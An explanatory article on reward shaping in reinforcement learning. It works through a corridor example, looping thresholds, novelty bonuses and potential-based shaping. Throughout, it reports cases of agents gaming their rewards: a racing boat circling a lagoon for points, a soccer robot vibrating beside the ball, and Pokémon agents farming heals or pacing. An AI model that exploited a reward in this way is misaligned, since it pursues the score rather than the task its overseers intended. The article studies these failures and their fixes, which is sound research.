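# Why reward shaping is hard: how penalties cause inaction and bonuses cause repetition

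## Sparse rewards and why designers add to them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error from numerical scores. After the agent acts and receives a score, a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to make high totals more frequent. Researchers have used this method to train programs to play backgammon and Go, to control robots and, on a large scale since 2022, to improve the answers of language models. In reward shaping, the designer adds extra scores to those the task supplies, usually because the task's own scores come too rarely to learn from. Shaping can speed up learning a great deal, but badly chosen scores can lead the agent to collect the same small bonus forever or to stop acting altogether.

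### States, actions, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning proceeds in steps. At each step, the agent observes a state, its current situation (in chess, the position on the board), and chooses an action (a legal move). The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, a single number that may be positive, negative or zero. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and the rule may involve chance. An episode is one run of the task, which ends with success, failure or a time limit.

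Training does not aim to make any single reward large. It aims to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a whole episode, usually with later rewards counted for less. If r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.95, a delay of 14 steps cuts a reward's weight by about half. At γ = 1, delay does not reduce the weight at all. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, which is the average return over any randomness in the agent's choices and the environment's responses.

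The same terms apply to a language model. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), the policy is the model itself, and an episode is one complete response. Because every response ends, developers commonly set γ to 1.

### A corridor with a goal at the end

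Most of the calculations that follow use a small task in which an agent moves along a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5. The agent starts in cell 0, and the goal is cell 5. At each step it moves one cell left or right, except that a move left from cell 0 hits a wall and leaves it where it was. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Every other move gives 0. Cell 1 is called the "marker". It gives no reward yet, but it is the obvious place for a designer to put a bonus for setting off in the right direction. The discount factor is 0.95.

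An agent that walks straight to the goal collects the rewards 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. Its return is 10 × 0.95⁴, or about 8.1. (The exponent is four because the first reward is not discounted.) An agent that steps back once and has to retrace that step arrives two moves later, so its return falls to 10 × 0.95⁶, or about 7.4. An agent that never arrives gets 0. Discounting alone therefore makes walking straight to the goal the optimal policy.

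### Why a rare reward is hard to learn from

The corridor has a sparse reward, which is zero except on a rare event such as success. Sparse rewards cause trouble at the start of training, when the agent in effect acts at random. The learning algorithm improves the policy by comparing the results of different actions, and if every episode so far has returned 0, there are no differences to learn from.

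This hardly matters in such a short corridor. Five random moves all go right with probability 1/2⁵, or 1 in 32, and an agent that wanders without a time limit reaches the goal after 30 moves on average. It matters much more in longer tasks where a single mistake ends the episode. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) describes a chain of states with two actions in each. One action leads a step further along the chain, the other ends the episode, and only the last state gives a reward. If success takes N correct choices in a row, a random agent succeeds once in 2ᴺ episodes on average. That is about a thousand episodes for ten choices and about a million for twenty. For fifty choices it is more than a quadrillion, which would take about 36,000 years at a thousand episodes a second.

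Learners commonly take the action that looks best so far and occasionally take a random one instead. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) call this dithering in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, and argue that the time it takes to learn can still grow exponentially with the number of states. Before the first success, no action looks best, so dithering does no better than acting at random. Researchers still use this problem as a test. For example, *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) includes a grid called DeepSea, where the action that leads towards the treasure differs from cell to cell, so an agent cannot succeed by repeating one action. In a grid N cells wide, a random policy finds the treasure with probability 2⁻ᴺ per episode.

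Even after reaching the goal, the agent has only a single number for a long string of decisions and must work out which of them led to the reward. This is called the temporal credit assignment problem. In *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Laud (2004) measured this difficulty using what he called the reward horizon, which is roughly how many decisions an agent must look ahead before the rewards along the way are enough to identify a good action. At the start of the corridor, the horizon is five moves because no shorter sequence contains a reward. In a version of backgammon that rewards only a win, the horizon can be the whole game. Laud proved that a learner that exploits a short horizon can find a nearly optimal policy in a time that depends on the number of states within the horizon, not on the size of the whole task.

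More frequent rewards do not always make a task easier, as Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) found in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*. They defined reward density as the share of possible moves that give more than the base reward; in the corridor it is one in ten. They then took a small map with 101 possible moves, three of which reached the goal and gave a reward, and disabled up to four of the unrewarded moves. This raised the density slightly, but an agent exploring at random for 200,000 steps reached the exit less often. Difficulty depends on whether the rewards are near the steps the task requires, and most sparse tasks give no reward for those steps.

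### Adding rewards along the way

Reward shaping tries to give the program feedback before it reaches the goal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines it in the usual way, as replacing the task's own reward R with R′ = R + F, where F is an extra amount that depends on the state, the action and the next state. F may be positive (a bonus) or negative (a penalty). In chess, an example from Wiewiora's encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping* (2017), the natural reward comes from winning the match, and a designer who wants the program to learn sooner might add a reward for progress towards a win. In the corridor, the designer might add 1 for stepping on the marker or subtract a little for every move.

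Reward shaping is popular partly because it is so easy to apply, although standard textbooks advise against it. Laud points out that any ordinary learning algorithm can run on the shaped task as if it were a separate problem. But the shaped task really is a separate problem, which makes shaping dangerous. The algorithm receives one number per step and cannot distinguish the part the designer meant as the goal from the part meant as a hint.

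Added rewards can help. In a second experiment, Molinghen and Lenaerts trained a team of agents to cross a small grid with two laser beams. The agents had to cross the beams to reach the exits, but the task gave no reward for crossing. The researchers added a reward for each agent's first crossing of each beam, in a form that left the optimal policy unchanged, and the agents learned a good policy much faster. When the researchers delayed the added reward by one to four steps, longer delays led to worse results. The density of reward was the same in all these versions, so the difference came from the timing.

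The word "shaping" comes from animal training. *The World's First Look at Shaping* (Peterson, 2001) traces the practice to a day in 1943 when the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two graduate students taught a pigeon to bowl in a Minneapolis flour mill. They rewarded successive approximations, meaning any behaviour a little closer to the one they wanted, rather than waiting for the bird to knock a ball down a miniature alley by accident. Skinner first used the term in print in 1951, in a *Scientific American* article on teaching animals. His method for teaching a dog to hold its head high was to sight a line on the far wall, reward the dog whenever its head rose above the line, and then choose a higher line and reward the dog only for clearing that one.

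Roboticists and machine-learning researchers took up the idea of shaping in the 1990s. In *Robot shaping*, Dorigo and Colombetti (1994) used reinforcement learning to train simulated and real robots towards a target behaviour. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) applied the method of successive approximations to a mobile robot. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal, and described shaping as a recent borrowing from behavioural psychology.

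The word "shaping" came to have more than one meaning. Konidaris and Barto (2005), in *Autonomous Shaping*, distinguish between gradually making a task harder as the agent masters easier versions and adding intermediate rewards to a task that stays the same. "Reward shaping" means the second. It differs from Skinner's work with the dog, in which he moved the line up the wall and stopped rewarding heights the dog had already mastered. A bonus in a reward function usually keeps rewarding the same thing at the same rate, however skilled the agent becomes.

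### A changed optimum and a stuck learner

When a shaped agent misbehaves, there are two quite different things that may have gone wrong.

The added reward, F, can change which policy is optimal. A reward function and a discount factor together rank all possible policies by their expected return. Knox stresses in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that this ranking exists before any training starts: "Learning is not a consideration." Adding F can reorder the ranking, and Konidaris and Barto warn that shaping rewards may alter the optimal solution.

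Suppose the corridor had a side room opening off the start, and the designer gave a bonus of 1, once per episode, for looking in. An agent that visits the room takes one move to enter and one to return, then reaches the goal on its seventh move. Its return is 1 + 10 × 0.95⁶, about 8.35. The straight walk still returns 8.15, so the detour is now the optimal policy, as it would be for any bonus above about 0.79. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the general point that a bonus the agent can collect only once cannot accumulate, but can still change which course of action has the highest return. A better algorithm or a longer training run would only find the detour more reliably.

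The other possibility is that the ranking is sound but the learner has settled on a poor policy. RiverSwim, another test in *Space-sampled Value Decay*, is an example. It too has six states in a row, but they lie in a river whose current runs to the left. Swimming left at the left end gives a reward of 5 each time, and swimming right at the right end gives 10,000. An episode lasts 200 steps, so an agent that stays at the left end collects 1,000. A single reward at the right end is ten times that, so the optimal policy is to swim right. But a learner that discovers the small reward first already has a policy that collects reward steadily, and its occasional random moves to the right bring no reward because the current carries it back before it reaches the right end.

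*Exploration by Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a more extreme version, a chain with a reward of 0.001 next to the start and 1 at the far end. In a long chain, a randomly exploring agent will almost never reach the far end within an episode. In both tests the small reward belongs to the original task, but a shaping bonus in the same place could trap a learner in the same way. Longer training helps only if the learner completes the long sequence by chance in the time available, which quickly becomes unlikely as the sequence gets longer because of the 2ᴺ scaling. Many training schedules also reduce random actions over time, which makes a late escape even less likely.

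*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) warns that shaping may create "artificial local optima" or bias the agent towards inferior strategies. These two problems can look identical, since in both cases the agent stays near a small reward and doesn't complete the task. If the task is small enough to calculate returns, a designer can tell them apart by comparing the learned behaviour with the intended behaviour under the shaped reward. The problem is the reward itself if the learned behaviour has the higher return, whereas the agent is stuck in a local optimum if the intended behaviour does.

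The remedy depends on the cause. If the bonus has changed the optimal policy, the designer can remove it, shrink it (below 0.79, in the case of the side room), or give it a form such as potential-based shaping, which *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If the learner is stuck, it needs different experience. The designer can begin with easier versions of the task, start some episodes close to the goal, or use more purposeful exploration. For instance, in the method of Osband and colleagues, the agent randomly draws one plausible estimate of each action's value and acts on it for a whole episode, so it sometimes persists through a long stretch without reward. In the corridor with the side room, this method would only find the detour sooner, because the bonus has made the detour optimal. And a bonus that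 leaves the optimal policy unchanged does not guarantee that a particular learner will ever reach that policy.

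## How a repeatable bonus makes looping the best policy

The agent could collect the bonus in the corridor's side room only once per episode, so at worst the bonus added two moves to its route. If an agent can collect a bonus repeatedly, it may never finish the task. A few lines of algebra show when this happens and explain several of the best-known failures of reward shaping.

### When looping beats going to the goal

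Suppose the designer pays a bonus b every time the agent enters the marker, cell 1. The agent's first move takes it there. If it then steps back to cell 0 and returns, it collects b again, and it can repeat this every two moves for as long as the episode lasts. With no time limit, the return from looping is

b + γ²b + γ⁴b + … = b/(1 − γ²)

An agent that walks straight to the goal collects b once and then the 10, so its return is b + 10γ⁴. Looping is better when b/(1 − γ²) is larger than b + 10γ⁴, which simplifies to

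b > 10γ²(1 − γ²)

At γ = 0.95, the threshold is about 0.88. A designer who picked the round number 1 for the bonus would exceed it, and looping would return 10.3, compared with 9.1 for the straight walk.

Looking at a single decision gives the same condition and makes the reason clearer. When the agent is on the marker, it is four moves from the goal, which is worth 10γ³, or 8.57, from there. One more lap brings a bonus on the second move, worth 0.95b, but delays the goal by two moves, which reduces the goal's value by 9.75%, or about 0.84. The lap is worth taking if 0.95b is more than 0.84, which means b must be more than 0.88. After the lap, the agent is back on the marker and faces the same choice. If it takes one lap, it therefore takes another every time, and it never reaches the goal even though each decision only delays it by two moves.

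This is why a bonus can more easily keep an agent looping when its discount factor is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, delaying the goal by two moves reduces its value by only 2%, so a bonus of 0.20 is enough to sustain the loop.

| Discount factor γ | Threshold bonus, goal reward 10 | Threshold bonus, goal reward 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 8.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 0.999 | 0.020 | 0.20 |

In this corridor, the threshold peaks at 2.5, when γ is about 0.71. At lower values of γ, the threshold falls because the agent discounts the goal so heavily that even a small bonus nearby outweighs it. Designers can't easily avoid the problem by choosing a low γ, because long tasks need a high one. Even at γ = 0.95, a reward 100 moves away keeps less than 1% of its value.

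A designer can respond by raising the goal reward. The last column of the table shows that this raises the threshold in proportion, so the ratio of the bonus to the goal reward matters. A bonus of 1 is safe with a goal reward of 100 at γ = 0.99 but unsafe at γ = 0.999. The threshold also depends on the distance to the goal. If a loop takes n moves and the goal, worth G, is d moves from the place that gives the bonus b, looping wins when b > Gγᵈ⁻ⁿ(1 − γⁿ). Moving the goal from four to 50 moves beyond the marker lowers the threshold at γ = 0.95 from 0.88 to 0.08. A designer who tunes the two rewards on a short version of a task may therefore find that the agent loops again on the long version.

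A time limit caps how long the agent can loop but doesn't stop it from looping. With γ = 1 and a limit of 100 moves, an agent that can see the clock does best to step on and off the marker until move 95 and then walk to the goal, which earns it 48 bonuses and the goal reward of 10. This plan is best for any positive bonus below 5. If the agent can't see the clock and has to choose between looping throughout and walking straight to the goal, looping earns more once b is above 10/49, again about 0.20.

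A bonus below the threshold can still leave a learner stuck in the loop. At γ = 0.95 and b = 0.5, looping returns 5.1 and walking to the goal returns 8.6, so the optimal policy is still to walk to the goal. But an agent that has never reached the goal has no experience of the higher return, and the loop is only one move away.

### The bicycle, the soccer robot and the boat

Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated bicycle is the oldest standard example. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

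Circling was rewarded because the agent received a bonus for moving closer to the goal but no penalty for moving away. If the goal is far off, a bicycle on a circle of radius 20 metres gets about 40 metres closer during one half of the lap and loses the same 40 metres during the other half. A lap is about 126 metres long, so the agent earned reward for progress equal to roughly a third of the distance it rode, and it could keep doing so without ever arriving. The two researchers recognized the cause, writing that their reward function "actually rewarded" the circling. Their diagnosis suggests adding a penalty for riding away. They went on to train an agent that balanced and rode to the goal.

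In a 2016 lecture on the theorem of Ng and colleagues, Toryn Klassen gave a simple version of this problem with a few states in a row. Each move has a reward of -1, reaching the goal adds 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move toward the goal. A step forward then yields 2 and a step back yields -1, so the agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back. Because Klassen's version has no discounting, repeating this enough times earns more than the 100 for reaching the goal, or any other finite reward the designer chooses.

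Lecturers sometimes tell the bicycle story differently. In the version Parr gives his students in *Shaping* (2024), the agent gets extra reward for balancing and circles because turning towards the goal risks a fall. That could happen, but the mechanism differs from the one in the 1998 description, which is first-hand.

The soccer robot, which Ng and colleagues reported in 1999, is a simpler case. It was supposed to score goals, and because a player needs the ball to score, the designers added a reward for touching it. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and "vibrate", touching it as often as it could instead of trying to score. Parr considers rescaling the two rewards but finds them hard to balance. By the loop condition, if the robot can touch the ball every second step, and scoring takes 100 steps and ends the episode, then at γ = 0.99 a touch needs to be worth only about 0.7% of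 a goal for vibrating to be the better policy.

The boat comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. CoastRunners is a racing game that gives no points for progress around the course. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappeared some time after being hit. It turned in a wide circle, timed to knock over each target just as the target reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the agent still scored on average 20% more than human players.

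Clark and Amodei add that no boat could reach such a score by completing the course normally. Circling therefore had the higher return, so the reward was at fault and the agent was not stuck. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) classify the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. It is a slightly awkward example of shaping, since OpenAI trained on the game's own score and added nothing to it, but the agent's incentive was the same either way.

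OpenAI's post suggests learning from human demonstrations, asking people to rate whole episodes, and training on many racing games so that the agent learns the usual aim of a race, but it doesn't report a fixed version of the boat agent. Krakovna and colleagues add that a weaker learning algorithm might have missed the lagoon and so behaved more as the designers intended, which means that a reward function that looks safe with one algorithm may fail with a better one.

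### Healing and pacing in Pokémon Red

Similar loops occur in current work. In *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained agents on roughly the first fifth of Pokémon Red, a 1996 role-playing game in which the player explores a large map and uses a team of trained creatures to fight battles. Progress takes tens of thousands of button presses, so they added several rewards. The agent got 2 for each completed event (such as winning a trainer battle), 0.005 for each map position it had not yet visited in the episode, and a reward for its creatures' levels. It also got a healing reward of 2.5 times the fraction of health that a creature regained.

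The healing reward was meant to keep the team healthy, since a healthy team gets further. But restoring one creature from near zero to full health earned almost 2.5, more than an event did. Creatures lose health in every fight, and the agent was rewarded for restoring health but not penalized for losing it. The bicycle's reward function treated distance the same way.

Whether the agent exploited the healing reward depended on its first creature. Agents that started with Bulbasaur learned to seek out battles with wild Zubats in the Mt. Moon cave. Bulbasaur and Zubat each have a move that drains health from the opponent, so the battles went on almost endlessly and the agents kept earning the reward. These agents healed 399 times per episode on average, compared with 23 for skilled human players. None reached Cerulean City, the next town, but 26% did when the researchers removed the healing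 reward.

The same healing reward, at the same size, did some good for agents that started with another creature, Squirtle, so removing it had a downside. These agents seldom farmed the reward (about 13 heals per episode), and 27% of them beat the game's second gym leader with it, compared with 7% without it. Agents without the reward seem to have done worse because they stopped visiting the centres that restore health, which are also where defeated players restart, and so had to walk back from the beginning after every defeat. The exact percentages are uncertain because results varied a lot between the five training runs in each condition.

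In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) trained agents on the opening minutes of the same game and found almost the same loop as in the corridor. Their early agents paced between two tiles because each move earned a small reward. Their discount factor was 0.999, well within the range where small bonuses are dangerous. At that setting, a reward of 0.2 per move adds up to 200 if the agent keeps moving forever, while reaching the tall grass, the goal of one training stage, earned 20 in their final reward table.

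### Novelty bonuses and the noisy TV

All these bonuses give the same reward however often the agent collects them. Researchers have long tried to design bonuses that shrink with repetition, by rewarding the agent for what is new to it. The simplest version counts visits. Suppose the marker gives a bonus of 5/√n on the agent's nth visit. The bonus starts far above the corridor's threshold of 0.88, so the agent loops at first. At the 33rd visit the bonus falls below the threshold, and from then on the best policy is to walk to the goal.

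Counting fails when the agent sees the world through a camera, because it rarely sees exactly the same image twice. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used prediction error instead. Alongside the policy, they trained a second network to predict what the agent would see next from its current view and action. The network predicted a compressed summary of the image, since predicting every pixel worked badly. The bonus was the squared difference between the prediction and what followed. In places the agent has seldom visited, the predictions are poor and the bonus is high. As the agent returns, the network trains on what happens there, the error shrinks, and the bonus fades.

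A prediction-error bonus can work very well. In a maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the room furthest from the start, agents trained on that reward alone never found it. Agents that also received the bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

However, the bonus fades only if the agent's surroundings are predictable. A screen might have one pixel that turns black (0) or white (1) at random each time the agent presses a button. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 whichever colour comes up, so the squared error is 0.25. The agent can't reduce this error by learning, so it keeps earning a bonus of 0.25 per press. At γ = 0.99, pressing the button forever has a return of 25, compared with 9.6 for going from the start of the corridor to its goal.

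This is the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues had not seen it in the video games they tested, so they created it by adding a television to the maze and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, but some agents still learned to collect the goal reward consistently after long enough training.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the noisy TV problem to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, before the problem had that name. The paper also explains why two natural fixes fall short. One is to predict only the features that the agent's actions can affect, which filters out a television in the background but fails once the agent holds the remote control. The other is to go back to counting visits, which avoids noisy TVs in small grid worlds but is impractical when there are very many distinct states.

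The harm a noisy TV does depends on how varied its noise is. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), adding a noisy TV to a grid lowered the success rate of an agent with a novelty bonus (random network distillation, which rewards unfamiliar observations) by about 11%. The rate fell by about 8% for an agent trained by a goal-directed method without such a bonus. The agent with the bonus also spent two to four times as long in the TV's room as the other agent. But the grid had only 371 states, including the noise, so an agent could eventually become familiar with all of them, whereas a screen of random static keeps showing new images.

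Recent methods try to reward only surprise that the agent can learn from. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) call the problem still open and reward improvement in prediction. Their bonus compares the prediction network's current error with its expected error before the last update. On the random pixel both errors are 0.25, so the bonus is zero. On a corridor that the network is just learning to predict, the current error is smaller than the earlier one, so the agent receives a bonus for the difference. In their tests, agents with this bonus explored more of a 3D maze and scored higher on Atari games than agents with earlier bonuses.

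Another approach trains several prediction networks and gives the agent a bonus where their predictions disagree. Every network learns to predict 0.5 for the random pixel, so the bonus disappears even though the predictions remain wrong. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, compared such bonuses with others on grid puzzles with and without a noisy TV. With the noisy TV, agents with the two disagreement-based bonuses kept solving the puzzles throughout training, while agents with the other bonuses dropped to near-zero success.

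A bonus based on disagreement alone can still reward a smaller loop. Many of these agents plan by simulating short sequences of moves, 15 steps in this case, and the networks don't update during the simulation. A simulated path can therefore cross a junction where the networks disagree over and over and collect the full bonus each time. Joseph and colleagues subtract from each step's disagreement whatever earlier steps in the same sequence have already accounted for, so a second crossing adds little. In one multi-room puzzle without a television, this correction, together with a term that damps very small disagreements, produced about ten times as many successes as plain disagreement. In another puzzle without a television, however, a rival bonus based on the variety of states visited produced roughly twice as many successes as the corrected method.

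### Simple repairs and their limits

Designers have simpler options for ordinary bonuses, those attached to a place or an event. The first is to give the bonus only once per episode. This removes the loop in the corridor, because a second visit to the marker brings no reward and delays the goal.

If the agent can earn a bonus only once, it needs some memory of where it has been. An agent that observes only its current cell cannot tell whether moving from cell 0 to cell 1 will earn the bonus this time. Both Pokémon projects therefore gave the agent an extra image marking where it had already been. Mudireddy and Patibandla compared agents with and without that image. Agents with it reached an average of 48 distinct positions per episode, compared with 34 for those without it.

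A larger problem is that one-time bonuses add up when there are many of them. Pleines and colleagues gave their exploration reward only once per map position, so agents could not collect it repeatedly by pacing. Without this reward, the agents hardly left the first town. With it, they averaged about 21 points per episode for new positions and 104 for events. When the researchers made the exploration reward ten times larger, the agents averaged about 164 points for positions and 33 for events, and only 4% beat the first gym leader, compared with 99% before. The thousands of small rewards available across the map together outweighed the rewards for advancing the story, even though no agent was looping.

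Capping the total bonus is a looser version of the same idea. Suppose the marker gives a reward of 1 per visit up to a total of 5, at γ = 0.95. The agent's best policy is to collect all five rewards and then go to the goal, for a return of 9.5, against 9.1 for going straight there. It still wastes eight moves, but it leaves once the marker has no more reward to give. A cap guarantees that the agent finishes only if the episode is long enough for it to reach the cap and then the goal.

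A softer cap reduces the bonus without ending it. To discourage the agent from fighting easy battles forever, Pleines and colleagues cut their reward for levels to a quarter of its original rate once the team's levels added up to 22. It's unclear how much any version of this reward helped. Agents trained without it completed slightly more milestones on average (4.6, against 4.2), but the difference was well within the variation between runs.

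A third repair is to let the agent collect bonuses along the way and subtract them when it reaches the goal, so that a successful episode earns the same total reward as in the original task. In the corridor, this makes the problem worse, because it in effect penalizes reaching the goal, while an agent that never finishes keeps all its bonuses. The straight walk now returns b + γ⁴(10 − b) and looping still returns b/(1 − γ²), so the bonus above which looping is the better policy falls from 0.88 to 0.81.

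The subtraction works only if every episode ends and the designer applies it at the end of each one, including those that run out of time. If rewards are discounted, the designer must subtract b/γᵏ for a bonus b collected k moves before the end, because the subtraction is discounted over k more moves than the bonus. Every policy then has the same return it would have without the bonuses. But a single large subtraction at the end of the episode brings back the credit assignment problem that shaping was supposed to ease.

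The remaining option is to penalize moving away, which is the fix needed in the bicycle example. In the corridor, the designer would give a bonus of b for stepping from cell 0 to the marker and a penalty of b for stepping back. (Entering the marker from cell 2 must earn no bonus, or the agent can loop on that side instead.) Shuttling back and forth then returns b/(1 + γ), which is always less than the b that the straight walk collects before reaching the goal. If the penalty is too small, looping is still better than walking to the goal. With a bonus of 2 and a penalty of 1, for example, looping returns 10.8 and walking to the goal returns 10.1.

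Penalties for looping can cause problems if they are too large. Mudireddy and Patibandla tried to stop their agents from pacing by penalising them for returning to a tile more than three times, repeating short patterns of button presses, and staying near the same spot. Their first penalties were so large that training collapsed. They cut the penalties by a factor of ten, to between 0.02 and 0.2, and the share of episodes with heavy looping fell from 41.2% to 4.7%.

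That is a large drop, but the measure favours the method because it counts nearly the same behaviour that the penalties target. The researchers counted an episode as looping if the agent visited one tile more than ten times or set off the pattern detector more than twenty times. Agents with the penalties left the house in about 65% of episodes and reached the tall grass in about 60%, but the researchers did not report how often agents without the penalties completed these tasks. The design also gives a small bonus for breaking out of a repeated pattern, which an agent could in principle collect many times by starting patterns in order to break them.

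Penalties of this kind prevent only the loops that the designer has thought of. In a larger task, the agent can return to the same place in many ways, and if the designer misses one, the agent can still earn a net bonus by repeating it. Parr's general rule for the case without discounting is that the added rewards around any loop should sum to zero. Potential-based shaping satisfies this rule for every loop because each added reward is the difference between two states' scores, so the agent loses on the return whatever it gained on the way out.

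## Potential-based shaping: a bonus that looping cannot increase

In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state s a number, its potential, written Φ(s). When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an added reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

At each step, F is the potential of the state the agent enters, discounted by one step, minus the potential of the state it leaves. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding F to the task's own reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. This holds for any function Φ, whether it is a careful estimate of progress or a set of random numbers.

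### Why the added rewards cancel

The proof only requires adding up the rewards of one episode, in which the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The return counts the first reward in full, multiplies the second by γ and the third by γ², so the added rewards contribute the following amounts.

| Move | Contribution to the return |
|---|---|
| First | γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) |
| Second | γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) |
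| Third | γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) |

The first move adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. Every term in the middle cancels in this way (mathematicians call this a telescoping sum), and after n moves only the two ends are left:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends and γ is below 1, the first of these terms shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends, the term is zero as long as the final state has a potential of zero. In both cases, the agent's return with shaping is its original return minus Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

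This argument also applies to policies that are not optimal. A policy that falls 0.3 short of the optimum in the shaped task also falls 0.3 short in the original, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues reached the result differently, by considering one decision at a time. Shaping lowers the value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action in that state does not change.

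### The marker again

In the corridor, suppose the marker (cell 1) has a potential of 1 and every other cell has 0. Entering the marker gives a bonus of 0.95 × 1 − 0 = 0.95. Leaving it in either direction gives 0.95 × 0 − 1 = −1. This penalty comes one move after the bonus, so the return multiplies it by 0.95, and the two add up to zero.

An agent that steps on and off the marker forever therefore gets a return of 0. An agent that walks straight to the goal gains 0.95, loses it on the next move, and ends with about 8.1, the same as with no shaping. With an ordinary bonus of 1 on the marker, looping returned 10.3 and walking to the goal returned 9.1.

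The size of the potential doesn't affect this comparison. With a potential of 1,000, entering the marker gives 950 and leaving it gives −1,000, and the discounted total is still zero. The designer doesn't need to calculate a threshold, and the result doesn't depend on γ or on the distance to the goal.

The same method fixes the example in Klassen's lecture on Ng and colleagues, where a bonus of 3 for each step forward along a row of states made it worthwhile to go back and forth. Assigning potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row keeps the bonus and adds a penalty of 3 for each step back.

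### What one lap earns

The steps of a loop earn nonzero shaping rewards, here 0.95 and −1, and the total for a whole lap is often nonzero too, although people sometimes summarize the theorem by saying that a loop earns nothing. For example, a lap that starts and ends on the marker gives −1 and then 0.95 × 0.95, a total of about −0.10. In general, a lap of n moves from state s back to s contributes (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s), which is zero only if γ is 1 or the potential of s is 0.

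If the potential is negative, the agent gets a positive shaping reward for each lap, and also for standing still. Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the goal, γ is 0.99, and the agent waits 100 steps away. Each step of waiting gives 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1, and over an endless episode these rewards add up to 100 after discounting. An agent that walks to the goal also collects 100 in shaping rewards, because the total is −Φ(s₀) in both cases, but it collects them sooner and gets the goal reward as well.

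Over the whole return, the added rewards sum to the same total for every policy from a given starting state, so looping cannot raise that total. But if the task's own rewards favour a loop, as the score in the boat race did, the loop is still optimal after potential-based shaping.

### Why any other form can fail

Ng and colleagues also proved that if the added reward does not have the potential-based form, there is some environment in which it makes a worse policy look optimal.

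Suppose two routes lead from the same start to the same finish in the same number of moves. Potential-based rewards add the same total to both, since that total depends only on the start and finish. A different added reward might give 0.3 more on the first route. If the task itself gives 0.2 more on the second, the second route is better, but an agent trained on the combined reward prefers the first by 0.1. A designer who doesn't yet know the task's rewards can't rule this out.

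The converse establishes only that an added reward that is not potential-based can change the optimal policy in some environment. Many such rewards are harmless in a particular environment. For example, with an ordinary bonus of 0.5 on the marker and γ = 0.95, walking to the goal is still optimal because the bonus is below the threshold of 0.88. A penalty of any size for bumping into the wall beside cell 0 is also safe, since no optimal policy bumps into it. But the designer has to know the environment to be sure that either change is safe. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterizing the full set of changes to a reward function that preserve the optimal policies.

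### Choosing a potential

The theorem allows any Φ, but the designer still needs to choose one that helps the agent learn. Ng and colleagues tested two kinds in grid worlds. In the first grid, the agent had to travel from one corner to the opposite one. Each move gave a reward of −1, there was no discounting, and a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Since each attempted step toward the goal brings the agent roughly 0.8 cells closer, the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 roughly estimates the number of moves left. Ng and colleagues used minus that estimate as the potential, and also tried half of it to see how well a cruder estimate would work.

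In the second grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential depended on how many of the five stages the agent had finished. If the whole task takes about 40 moves, the formula gives a potential of −36 at the start, −28 after the first flag, −20 after the second, and so on. Each flag therefore gives an added reward of 8, which the agent can collect only once because the number of flags never falls. The experiments also included a more finely tuned estimate, and shaping sped up learning in them.

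Both potentials estimate the return that an optimal agent would get from each state onward. Ng and colleagues suggested this return as a good target for Φ, and the corridor shows why. An optimal agent gets 10 from cell 4, 9.5 from cell 3, and so on back to 8.15 at the start. With these numbers as potentials, the agent's total reward for each move, including the 10 for the goal, is as follows.

| Cell | Potential | Reward for moving right | Reward for moving left |
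|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.15 | 0 | −0.41 |
| 1 | 8.57 | 0 | −0.84 |
| 2 | 9.03 | 0 | −0.88 |
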